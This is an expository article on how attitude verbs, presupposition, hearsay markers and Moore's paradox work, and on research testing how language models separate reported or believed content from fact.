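# How language models tell reported and believed content from fact

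## What attitude verbs do to the clause they embed

An attitude report is a sentence that relates a person to a claim, as in "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia". The report can be true even though the claim is false, since Ada may believe this although the capital is Canberra. Language models often process such sentences in news copy, court records and medical notes, and in messages from users who write "I think" or "someone told me". A model that confuses the truth of the report with the truth of the claim may repeat Ada's mistake as fact, or it may deny that she holds the belief because the claim is false.

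In the sentence "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia", "believes" is an attitude verb, a verb that relates someone to a proposition. Other attitude verbs include "know", "think", "claim" and "doubt". The clause after the verb, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", is the embedded clause, written as p in formulas. "Ada believes that" is the attribution, which identifies who holds or reports p. An adverb such as "reportedly" can also serve as an attribution, without naming anybody.

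People easily confuse four questions about the Ada sentence: whether Ada believes p, whether p is true, what the speaker commits to, and what a language model that reads or writes the sentence itself holds about p. The sentence states that Ada believes p, but a reader needs some geography to know whether p is true. The speaker commits only to Ada's having the belief, and so can add "she is wrong, of course" without contradiction. Here, "holds" refers to either the answer the model gives when the prompt contains nobody's opinion or the information about p that researchers can read off its internal state. These two measures can differ.

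Tests of language models usually ask one question at a time. Belief confirmation questions ask whether a person believes p, regardless of whether p is true, while verification questions ask whether p is true, regardless of who believes it. For the Ada sentence, the correct answers are "Yes" and "No". A question's frame is the perspective it calls for, either a person's belief or reality. It also matters whose belief is at issue, since "Ada believes that p" is a third-person report and "I believe that p", from the user, is a first-person one. When a user says "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" and p is false, models often answer "No" or "Undeterminable" instead of the correct "Yes". This is the best-known result from the KaBLE benchmark.

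### Worlds that fit a belief

The standard account of attitude verbs goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is still the founding text of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. In some of them Sydney is the capital of Australia; in ours it is not. Hintikka proposed that every attitude sorts the worlds into those that fit it and those that do not. A later statement of the idea, from 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* reproduce, carries Hintikka's own warning that it is "slightly oversimplified". For belief, the definition is:

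"a believes p" is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world w′ compatible with what a believes at w.

In their course notes *Propositional attitudes*, Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020) work through a model with four worlds and a child who thinks there is a monster under her bed. The same set-up works for Ada. Let q be "it is raining in Perth", and suppose Ada is sure about the capital but has no idea about the weather.

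| World | p: Sydney is the capital | q: it is raining in Perth | Fits Ada's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (the actual world) | false | false | no |
| w1 | true | false | yes |
| w2 | false | true | no |
| w3 | true | true | yes |

The worlds that fit Ada's beliefs are w1 and w3. Since p is true at both, "Ada believes that p" is true at w0, although p is false there. The truth of the report depends only on w1 and w3. The model also gives the right result for q. It is raining at only one of Ada's two worlds, so she has no belief about whether it is raining.

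Now suppose Ada becomes unsure about the capital, so all four worlds fit her beliefs. "Ada believes that p" is then false, and so is "Ada believes that not p", which would need w0 and w2 to be the only worlds left. Lacking a belief is different from holding the opposite belief, though English speakers often don't distinguish the two.

The definition also rules out some bad inferences. The capital of Australia is Canberra, and Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it does not follow that Ada believes that Sydney is Canberra. The phrase "the capital of Australia" refers to Canberra in our world and to Sydney in the worlds that fit Ada's beliefs. Proper names are harder to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the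 same man. If both names refer to that man in every world, the definition cannot distinguish the two beliefs.

The definition of "know" uses the worlds compatible with what a person knows and requires the actual world to be among them, since whatever someone knows is true. Logicians call the relation between a world and the worlds compatible with what the person knows there reflexive, meaning that every world is related to itself. So if p is true at all the worlds compatible with what someone knows at w, p is true at w. In symbols, with K for "a knows that", this is Kp → p, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as uncontroversial. "Ada knows that Sydney is the capital" therefore cannot be true at w0, however sure she feels. Belief lacks this requirement, and w0 is in fact missing from Ada's belief worlds.

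In lecture slides on verbs of communication, the linguists Anand and Korotkova define "think" by the worlds compatible with what a person thinks and "say" by the worlds compatible with what the person says. "Claim" belongs with "say" because it reports a public commitment. The definition doesn't require what Ada says to match what she believes, or either to match the facts. She may claim p because she is lying or because her boss told her to, so "Ada claims that p" leaves open whether she believes p and whether p is true.

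The account has a serious weakness. If p is true in all of Ada's worlds, so is everything that follows from p, so the definition implies that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Esipova and colleagues add that mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so little Emma, the child with the monster, comes out as knowing that the square root of 60,025 is 245. False mathematical beliefs cause a worse problem. Suppose Ada believes that 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 times 13, it is not prime in any possible world. No world therefore fits her beliefs, and the definition implies that she believes everything. The correct answer to "Does Ada believe that 91 is prime?" is plainly "Yes", but that answer comes from the wording of the report, not from the semantics.

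### Factive verbs, negation and questions

"Ada does not know that Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true under the definition of knowledge, because Sydney is not the capital and nobody can know something false. But most people who hear the sentence infer that Sydney is the capital and that Ada is unaware of it. The definition requires the embedded clause to be true, but it doesn't capture that speakers who use "know" take the truth of that clause for granted.

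Kiparsky and Kiparsky's classic 1970 paper *Fact* examines that second property. It divides English predicates into factive ones, such as regret, ignore, be aware and be odd, and non-factive ones, such as believe, claim, allege, suppose and be likely. With a factive predicate, the speaker presupposes that the embedded clause is true and asserts something about it. Someone who says "Ada regrets that Sydney is the capital" presupposes that Sydney is the capital and asserts that Ada regrets it. Asserting a clause, however firmly, is different from presupposing it. "Be true" is on the non-factive list because someone who says "It is true that Sydney is the capital" is asserting that Sydney is the capital.

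Kiparsky and Kiparsky found that factive and non-factive verbs usually differ in grammar as well as meaning. Factive verbs accept "the fact that", so we can say "Ada regrets the fact that Sydney is the capital" but not "Ada believes the fact that Sydney is the capital" or "Ada claims the fact that Sydney is the capital". Non-factive verbs often accept an infinitive instead, so we can say "Ada believes Sydney to be the capital" but not "Ada regrets Sydney to be the capital". In a footnote, they class "know" and "realise" as factive in meaning but non-factive in grammar, which is one reason to check for factivity by meaning.

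The usual test for presupposition is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "Ada does not know that p" and "Does Ada know that p?" both still presuppose p. With "believe", the statement, the negation and the question all leave open whether p is true. A speaker who wants to reject the presupposition has to do so explicitly, as in "Ada doesn't *know* that Sydney is the capital; it isn't", where the speaker is objecting to the word "know" more than to anything about Ada.

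The first-person sentence "I don't realise that he has gone away" is anomalous because the speaker denies being aware of something the sentence takes for granted. But "I don't know that this isn't our car", another example from the paper, can express doubt. A user who writes "I don't know that Sydney is the capital" may likewise not be presupposing that it is.

The effect of a false presupposition depends on what a presupposition is. In *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, Karttunen (1973) distinguishes a semantic conception from a pragmatic one. On the semantic conception, a sentence has a truth value only if its presuppositions are true, so "Ada does not know that p" is neither true nor false when p is false. On the pragmatic conception, speakers presuppose p, and they can use the sentence sincerely only if they take p for granted and assume that the audience does too. They can still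 use it when p is false, as long as both sides accept p. In the plain logic of knowledge described above, the same sentence is true when p is false. Someone who writes a test with the options "true", "false" and "cannot tell" must choose among these positions before marking any answer wrong.

Karttunen mainly studies what happens to presuppositions inside the embedded clause. "Sydney is no longer the capital" presupposes that it once was. The speaker of "Ada knows that Sydney is no longer the capital" takes on that presupposition, so Karttunen classes "know" as a hole, which lets the presuppositions of its clause through. The speaker of "Ada said that Sydney is no longer the capital" can still think that it never was, so "say" is a plug, which blocks them. Conditionals are filters, which block some presuppositions and let others through. "If Sydney was once the capital, it is no longer the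 capital" does not commit the speaker to the view that it ever was. Karttunen finds "believe" and "think" less clear than they first appear and leans towards counting them as holes. Plugs also let presuppositions through when speakers use them about their own present act. "I ask you to stop" presupposes that you have been doing what you are asked to stop, but "Cecilia asked Fred to stop" does not presuppose this of Fred.

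*Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006) describes a procedure for detecting whether an author is committed to the truth or falsity of an embedded clause, which depends on both the type of clause and the meaning of the verb above it. "Ada forgot that she had locked the door" commits the author to a locked door, while "Ada forgot to lock the door" commits the author to an unlocked one. Negation reverses the inference with "forgot to" but doesn't change it with "forgot that", so a program has to work out the polarity of the whole sentence before it can judge a deeply embedded clause.

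### Pretence and hearsay

"Ada pretends that Sydney is the capital" suggests that Sydney is not the capital and that Ada does not believe it is. But the clause under "pretend" can be true, as in "Ada pretended that the door was locked, and it turned out that it was". Philosophers have had trouble finding an English verb that strictly requires a false clause, as "know" requires a true one. Even "fancy" does not, since what someone fancies can turn out to be true.

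"Reportedly" is an evidential marker, a word or ending that gives the source of a claim. Anand and Korotkova, in *Speech reports*, illustrate it with a Washington Post headline in which Florida "reportedly bans" the term "climate change". Many languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar. Turkish does so with the verb ending -mIş, and Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, has a set of endings. Pancheva and Rudin use the Quechua endings to show that evidential markers differ in whether they commit the speaker to the claim. A speaker who says "It is raining" with -mi has seen the rain, and one who uses -chá has inferred it, but both are committed to the claim that it is raining. A speaker who uses -si has heard about the rain from someone else and is not committed to the claim.

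Speakers can deny what they have just marked as hearsay, which is one sign that they aren't committed to its truth. In *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, AnderBois (2014) documents such denials in more than twenty languages. In Tagalog, for example, a speaker can use the hearsay marker *daw* to say that a man will come in an hour, then add that he really won't.

A claim marked as hearsay can still answer a question. Faller points out that speakers of Cuzco Quechua often use the reportative to settle the question under discussion, proposing the reported claim as the answer without vouching for it. English works much the same way. If someone asks where the parliament sits and is told "Reportedly in Sydney", the reply counts as an answer, and the listener may well book a flight based on it.

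| Expression | What follows about p | What follows about Ada | With negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada knows that p | p is true, and the speaker takes it for granted | She believes p | "Does not know": speaker normally still takes p for granted |
| Ada believes that p | Nothing | She believes p | "Does not believe": nothing |
| Ada claims that p | Nothing, though the word often hints at doubt | She has said p and may not believe it | "Does not claim": nothing |
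| Ada pretends that p | Usually that p is false | She acts as if p and normally does not believe it | "Is not pretending": no fixed inference |
| Reportedly, p | Someone has reported p; the speaker may offer it as an answer without vouching for it | Nothing | "Reportedly not p": someone has reported that p is false |

### "I believe" as a hedge

A person who looks out of the window and says "I believe it's raining" is usually talking about the weather. The philosopher J. O. Urmson described this use in *Parenthetical verbs* (1952). The verbs are called parenthetical because they can move around the sentence like a remark in brackets, as in "I believe Sydney is the capital", "Sydney is, I believe, the capital" and "Sydney is the capital, I believe". In all three, the speaker puts forward the claim that Sydney is the capital and uses "I believe" to show how much weight the hearer should put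 on it. Freitag summarises Urmson as holding that third-person reports are "psychological descriptions" and that first-person ones, in their parenthetical use, are not.

The difference shows when the speaker goes on to deny p. Ben can say "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital, but it isn't". Ada cannot sensibly say "I believe that Sydney is the capital, but it isn't". Philosophers have discussed such sentences since the Middle Ages, and they are now named after G. E. Moore, whose version was "p, but I do not believe that p". Ada's sentence is not contradictory under the possible-worlds definition, since her beliefs could be false and she could be the one to say so. It goes wrong because "I believe that p" already presents p to the listener as true, and the second half then denies it.

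Simons argues in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* that third-person reports can be parenthetical too. If someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and hears "Ada thinks it's Sydney", the embedded clause is the answer and "Ada thinks" gives its source. If the question is "Why is Ada looking for the parliament in Sydney?", the same reply explains Ada's behaviour, even if the embedded clause is false. Only the question differs, which suggests that "think" has one meaning with two conversational uses. This position is easier to defend than the view that the verb is ambiguous.

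Simons uses such cases to ask whether presuppositions come from the dictionary entries of particular words or from how people converse. Verbs like "discover" are hard to explain if presuppositions come from dictionary entries. When someone asks "Where is Ben?" and the speaker replies "Ada discovered that he's in Canberra", the speaker is still committed to Ben being in Canberra, but presents this as news, not as common ground.

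The right answer to "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is "Yes" on either reading of the first sentence. The question is about the speaker, and a speaker who uses "I believe" parenthetically, to offer p with reservations, still believes p to some degree. But the parenthetical use explains why a listener may reasonably respond to "I believe that Sydney is the capital" by talking about Canberra.

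### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. During pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text mixes plain statements with reports, rumours and corrections, and the prediction task doesn't label any of them as true or false. During instruction tuning, which comes next, developers train the model on examples of requests with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. This stage also affects how the model responds to users, such as whether it corrects a user who is wrong. Either stage could cause an odd reply to "I believe that Sydney is the capital".

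Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. For the Ada sentence, a model might write that the question is about Ada's belief and that Canberra is irrelevant. A chain of thought is useful but incomplete evidence of the computation that produced the answer.

The network does that computation in a stack of layers. At each layer it has, for every token, a list of numbers (often several thousand), called activations, that encodes what it has computed about that token so far. Attention moves information between tokens. When the network processes "Australia" in the Ada sentence, attention can bring in information from "Ada believes that". Without attention, the attribution could not affect how the network encodes the embedded clause. Most chatbots run on models that process text from left to right, so the position of the attribution matters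 too. In "Sydney is the capital of Australia, Ada believes", the attribution comes after the clause, so only the activations of later tokens can reflect that p was Ada's opinion.

Researchers study what activations encode with a truth probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. They start with a set of statements whose truth they know, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". They run each one through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token, as a vector h. Then they fit a weight vector v and a constant b so that

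P(true) = σ(v · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Researchers then try the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably on other subjects, since a probe that works only for capital cities may have learned something about capital cities.

A probe that passes shows that a simple formula can recover truth from the activations. The probe may still be relying on something that only correlates with truth, such as how often a statement appears in ordinary text. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. To test this, researchers change the activations along the direction v and check whether the answers change.

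An attitude report such as "Ada believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be true even though the clause it embeds is false. A probe's output at the last token might track whether the sentence is true, whether the clause is true, or whether Ada believes the clause. Plain statements such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the sentence and the claim are the same. Researchers also have to test whether a model encodes belief and reality separately at all.

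## What models infer from "know", "think", "claim" and "I don't believe"

Attitude verbs lead readers to conclusions that the sentence does not state. From "Ada knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia", a reader concludes that Sydney is the capital. From "Ada thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia", a reader may suspect that it isn't. When Ada says "Sydney is the capital of Australia", with no attitude verb, her listeners conclude that she believes it. Researchers have tested language models on all of these inferences, mostly by examining the models' answers rather than their activations.

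### From the verb to the truth of the clause

Most of this work uses natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. "Ada knows that Sydney is the capital" entails "Sydney is the capital". If "believes" or "claims" replaces "knows", the textbook label is neutral.

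White, Rudinger and colleagues (*Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, 2018) isolated the verb's contribution by writing sentences with almost no other content, such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and its negation. Ten annotators per sentence answered "Did that thing happen?" with "yes", "no" or "maybe or maybe not". The collection, MegaVeridicality2, has 3,938 sentences and covers English clause-embedding verbs in nine grammatical settings. The researchers had trained recurrent neural networks, the usual design before transformers, on four earlier collections of factuality judgments, and they tested these networks on the new sentences.

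The largest errors came from verbs that imply the clause is false. On a scale from about −3 (the event did not happen) to about 3 (it did), people rated "Someone faked that something happened" at −3.15, while the combined networks predicted 0.86. For "pretended that", people gave −2.11 and the networks 0.86, and for "lied that", −1.99 and 0.78. The networks did badly when a positive sentence implied that something did not happen, or when a negated sentence implied that it did. A combination of networks tested with the attitude verb blanked out did about as well as one that could see it, so these systems were mostly responding to sentence structure.

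Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, took 1,498 real sentences, with 137 verb constructions, from MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset, and made a negated copy of each. Three people rated the embedded clause of every sentence from −2 (definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). Verbs such as "think that" in theory imply nothing about whether the clause is true, but the raters tended to take it as true in the positive sentence and false in the negated one. Ross and Pavlick call this a veridicality bias. It is not obviously a mistake, because people are more often right than wrong about such things. If a reader has no other information, "Ada thinks that Sydney is the capital" is some evidence that Sydney is the capital.

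BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, had the same bias in a stronger form. People's ratings covered the whole scale, but BERT was nearly always more than 99% confident in positive sentences. For verbs that should support no conclusion, its label matched the human one 21% of the time in positive sentences and 44% in negated ones. For factive verbs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Unlike the recurrent networks, BERT clearly used the verb. When the researchers replaced a sentence's verb with "know that", BERT's predictions shifted to its usual pattern for "know that", provided that the new sentence was grammatical.

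Human ratings also varied a lot for a single verb. Raters gave 1.7 to the clause in "Everyone does not know that the CPI is the most accurate" and only 0.3 to the clause in "I do not know that I was born to succeed". The verb's textbook class explained about 11% of the variation in ratings across sentences. Ross and Pavlick conclude that teaching a system the verb classes would gain little, and that context matters more. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) takes the opposite position. Its central assumption is a clear line between factive and non-factive verbs, the only two classes it uses. The disagreement is partly about what an inference test should measure, since a test of what sentences mean needs a fixed answer for "know", while a test of what readers conclude has to let the answer vary. Fine-tuned models of the period fell short on the second kind of test. *NOPE*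 (2021), a collection of naturally occurring presuppositions, found that they handled simple triggers but missed the gradations in human judgment.

The CommitmentBank takes its passages from newspapers, fiction and telephone conversations. In each passage, the attitude verb appears under a negation, a question, a modal such as "might", or a condition. "Does Ada think that Sydney is the capital?" would be a typical case. At least eight readers rated how committed the speaker is to the truth of the embedded clause. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, kept the 556 passages on which readers largely agreed and turned them into an inference test. BERT, trained on MultiNLI and then on part of the CommitmentBank, scored 85.3 and people scored 95.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

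Five hand-written rules scored 71.3 on the same test. One marks the clause after a factive verb as true. Another marks the clause after "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" as false. This works because someone who says "I don't believe that Sydney is the capital" usually means "I believe that it isn't". Linguists call this pattern neg-raising. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) found that when a user reports a doubt with "I don't believe" or "I seriously doubt", the gap that models otherwise show between true and false claims in belief confirmation disappears or reverses.

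BERT did much better on passages that the five rules got right (89.4) than on the rest (68.5), which suggests it had learned something like the rules. Jiang and de Marneffe tested this by training a small classifier on BERT's activations to predict whether the attitude verb was factive. With BERT's parameters frozen, the classifier always predicted "non-factive". They conclude that BERT relied on other statistical clues. That may be right, but the classifier received only one summary vector for the whole passage, so it would have missed information about factivity that BERT stored at the verb.

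The first generation of chatbots also made mistakes on these inferences. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, started with pairs that are easy for people, such as "A balloon hit a light post" and "Something hit a light post". They then placed the premise under one of 23 presupposition triggers, most of them factive ("She realized that a balloon hit a light post"), or under one of 23 non-factive expressions ("I suspect a balloon hit a light post"). The correct label remains entailment under a trigger but becomes neutral under a non-factive expression. A separate set used adverbs such as "allegedly", "reportedly" and "supposedly", which also make the correct label neutral. The table gives the percentage of "entailment" answers.

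| Premise | Correct share | People | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("A balloon hit...") | 100 | 100 | 39 | 53 | 100 | 31 |
| Under a presupposition trigger | 100 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 100 | 32 |
| Under a non-factive expression | 0 | 0 | 51 | 57 | 97 | 30 |
| With "allegedly", "reportedly" and similar | 0 | 0 | 78 | 80 | 61 | 90 |

GPT-4 made all the simple inferences, but it also made them when "I suspect" or "I hope" cancelled them. It did better on pairs where the hypothesis named a broader category than the premise ("pansies" and "blue and purple pansies"), where its entailment answers fell from 70% for plain premises to 44% under non-factive expressions. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT gave more entailment answers under both factive expressions ("realised") and non-factive ones ("suspected") than for plain premises, as if any extra clause around the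 premise strengthened it. When asked to reason step by step, ChatGPT gave fewer entailment answers under both kinds of expression than for plain premises, so it still wasn't distinguishing between them.

People in this experiment answered "neutral" almost every time after non-factive expressions, although Ross and Pavlick's raters leaned towards believing the clause. The difference probably comes from the answer format. Raters can record a slight lean on a five-point scale, but they tend to answer "neutral" when the only other choices are true and false. So a model that treats "Ada thinks that p" as weak evidence for p may be reading the sentence as people do. This does not justify GPT-4's 97%, since the non-factive expressions included "I hope that", and hoping for something is no evidence that it has happened.

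All of these systems are now out of date, and later work has moved on to harder cases, such as the proviso problem. "If Ada has studied geography, she knows that Sydney is the capital" has the factive verb "knows" in its second half. An influential group of theories predicts that the sentence presupposes only that if Ada has studied geography, then Sydney is the capital. Most listeners instead infer that Sydney is the capital. But in "If Ada is a diver, she will bring her wetsuit", the conditional reading is natural, because being a diver is relevant to owning a wetsuit. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) studies the problem in language models. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compares people's judgments with those of models while varying how relevant the condition is to the presupposition, and also examines whether the models' explanations reflect the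 linguistic theory. A model that accepted everything under "know" as fact would make mistakes when the condition is relevant.

The more practical difficulty is that a user's question can presuppose something false. Someone who asks "When did Ada realise that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" takes the claim about Sydney for granted without asserting it, and a model that replies with a date accepts that claim. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) documents this weakness. A model could get every natural language inference item right and still have this weakness, because working out that "realise" presupposes the claim is a separate step from objecting that the claim is false.

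### From "thinks" to a suspicion that the clause is false

A speaker who takes p to be true can normally say "Ada knows that p". When a speaker says "Ada thinks that p" instead of using the stronger verb, listeners may conclude that p is doubtful or false. Linguists call this inference an anti-presupposition. It is weaker than the inference from "know" that p is true, since "Ada thinks that Canberra is the capital, and she's right" is acceptable.

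Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found a trace of it in both models and people. They used short stories based on the false belief task, a standard test in developmental psychology. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes back, and the story ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The right completion is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge. In the control version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right completion is "fridge". Half of the stories ended instead with "David looks for the wine in the", which does not mention his belief. The researchers also varied which place the story mentioned first and which last, producing 192 passages from 12 scenarios.

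For each passage, they took the difference between the log probabilities that a model gave to the original place and the new one. They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They compared the models with 613 people who had each completed one passage in an earlier study.

The models were only moderately good at keeping track of who had seen what. In 14 of the 41 models, whether the character had witnessed the move made a reliable difference to the completion. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The character's knowledge affected every model's answers less than it affected people's, and no model's probabilities fully accounted for the human pattern.

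Both language models and people were more likely to name the original place, where the object no longer was, when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for". In the statistical model fitted to the human answers, the change from "thinks" to "looks for" had a coefficient of −1.02, so the odds of naming the original place were about 2.8 times as high with "thinks", with everything else in the story held constant. The median coefficient for the 41 language models was −1.08, and the human value fell at the 49th percentile of the models' values. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it also appeared in all seven of the larger models that the researchers tested separately, with up to 72 billion parameters.

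Trott and colleagues suggest that a model could learn this just from how a word is used in text. If "X thinks that p" often appears where p is uncertain or false, the model can learn that association. To work out what David saw, the reader has to keep track of the situation, which may be harder to learn from text alone. This would explain why the models matched people on the verb but not on the story.

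The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verb well enough to establish that explanation. The passages come from a study that was not designed to test anti-presuppositions, and "looks for" differs from "thinks" in more than factivity. It describes an action, and people in stories often look where they will find the thing. A version ending "David knows the wine is in the" would have been a better control. Without it, the result shows that models favour the outdated location more after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the anti-presupposition is one good explanation among others. The sample also leaves out the leading commercial models, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what those models can do.

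This result is compatible with the veridicality bias, in which "thinks" counted in favour of p, because the two experiments gave readers different information. Ross and Pavlick's raters usually had no independent knowledge of p, so somebody's belief in it was useful evidence. The readers of the wine story already knew where the wine was, so "thinks" could only affect their guess about David's belief, and it made a false belief seem more likely. For a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital, the Ada sentence is like the wine story.

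### From asserting p to believing p

Moore's paradox is a useful test of whether a model infers belief from assertion, because its literal meaning contains no contradiction. When Ada says "Sydney is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that", the conflict arises only because asserting the first half presents her as believing it, and the second half denies that she does.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave the test to 12 models, each with and without a chain of thought. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers wrote 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each. The Moorean sentence was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", the coherent one ended "but that's okay", and the contradiction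 ended "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had made the statement, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. They worded the question in five ways to reduce the effect of any one phrasing.

All the models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with a chain of thought accepted the coherent sentence most often, the contradiction least often and the Moorean sentence in between, as people do in the same task. A chain of thought made every model family accept the Moorean sentence less often. Qwen and Haiku then rejected it, while K2 and Gemma still accepted it about half the time.

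A model might have memorised that sentences of this form are odd, since philosophers have written about them for decades. The researchers tested this by changing the words while keeping the meaning, for example with "but I don't think it is", or by inserting other text between the two halves. In every family, the models accepted the changed sentences no more often than the original, though a few individual models accepted some of them more often. Gemma 31B, and Haiku without a chain of thought, accepted "but I don't think it is" more often, possibly because it reads as "but I think it isn't".

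The researchers then kept the sentence but changed the situation. In the new prompt, a teacher asks pupils to read out the sentence on their worksheets and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud does not commit the reader to it. The same would be true of Ada if her worksheet said that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

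| Sentence | Rise in acceptance when read aloud, with chain of thought (points) | Without (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half on the worksheet | 53 | 40 |
| Coherent | 6 | 15 |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | 10 |

The third row controls for the possibility that the classroom story merely made the models more tolerant of strange remarks. In that case, acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" would have risen too. It hardly did, so the models were responding to whether Robin was reading words out or asserting them.

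### The speaker and the listener

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know how models recognise that the sentence is odd. Their benchmark for a good explanation is the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works out what a speaker means by considering what a speaker would say in each possible situation. To follow the calculation with Ada as the speaker, let p be "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and let M be "Sydney is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that". As in the possible-worlds table, p may be true or false.

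| State | Is p true? | Ada's evidence | Ada's belief | What she does | Can she sensibly say M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | for p | p | asserts | no |
| s2 | yes | none | no view | asserts | no |
| s3 | yes | for p | not p | asserts | yes |
| s4 | no | for not p | not p | reads "p" aloud | yes |

State s2 is Moore's classic case. State s3 is unusual, and the researchers compare it to someone who has seen the safety inspection of a glass walkway and can vouch for it, but still can't bring herself to believe the walkway will hold. Philosophers debate whether s3 really makes M sensible, and this becomes important later.

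Ada can say one of four things: p, not p, "I don't know whether p", or M. The calculation starts with a literal listener, who considers only whether the words are true. M is true in s2 and s3, where p holds and Ada does not believe it. If all four states are equally likely beforehand, the literal listener who hears M gives s2 and s3 a probability of 0.5 each. Next comes a speaker, who prefers the statements that narrow things down most. Each statement gets a weight of one divided by the number of states in which it is true. That is 1/3 for p, 1 for not p, and 1/2 each for "I don't know" and M. In s2 the first, third and fourth of these statements are true, so the plain speaker chooses M with probability

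(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.375.

Finally the pragmatic listener reasons backwards from this speaker. Hearing M, the listener gives each state a probability in proportion to how likely the speaker would be to say M there:

L(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S(M | s).

The plain speaker says M with probability 0.375 in both s2 and s3, and never in s4, so this listener again assigns probability 0.5 to each of s2 and s3. It still makes both errors, accepting Moore's classic case and ruling out the pupil who reads from a worksheet.

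Zheng and colleagues repair this with norms for what a speaker may say. The norm of reading lets Ada say what is on the page, true or not, so in s4 she may say p or M, with weights 1/3 and 1/2, which normalize to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. For assertions they try two norms that philosophers have defended. The justification norm allows a speaker to assert only what her evidence supports, and the belief norm only what she believes. Both forbid M in s2, where Ada has neither evidence nor belief. In s3 her evidence supports p but she believes not p, so the justification norm allows M and the belief norm forbids it. With the norm of reading and the justification norm together, the speaker says M only in s3 and s4. A listener who hears M therefore considers only those two states, which is the answer in the table.

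If models worked like this, their judgments as listeners should follow from their own behaviour as speakers. To test that, the researchers expanded the set to 12 states, which they drew from about 10,500 explanations per utterance that the models had proposed. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of the four things in each state. In a separate prompt, they asked which states Robin could have been in when saying them. They also asked whether each statement was literally true in each state, and models did well on this question. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked M as true in the seven states where p holds and Robin does not believe it, and almost nowhere else. So this model distinguishes the facts from Robin's belief when a prompt states them separately.

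As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models followed the belief norm more closely than the justification norm. In s3, where the evidence is for p and the belief is against it, they would have Robin say "not p", and hardly any would have Robin say M. As listeners, they accepted M in more states. Given M, they often allowed that Robin might be in s3, where their own speaker would not have said it. With a chain of thought, such false positives made up 27% to 58% of the states that the speaker had ruled out, depending on the family, compared with 2% to 34% without one. A few models, such as K2 36B, matched their own speakers in every state.

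### Do the models recall a rule?

The researchers conclude from this mismatch that the models don't judge the Moorean sentence by reasoning about the speaker. A separate model sorted 1,741 of the models' chains of thought by the steps they contained. When the prompt gave no context, 70% named Moore's paradox, or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When the context made M sensible, most chains found another reading, such as Robin reporting what the notes said. No chain derived what Robin was entitled to assert from Robin's evidence and belief. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

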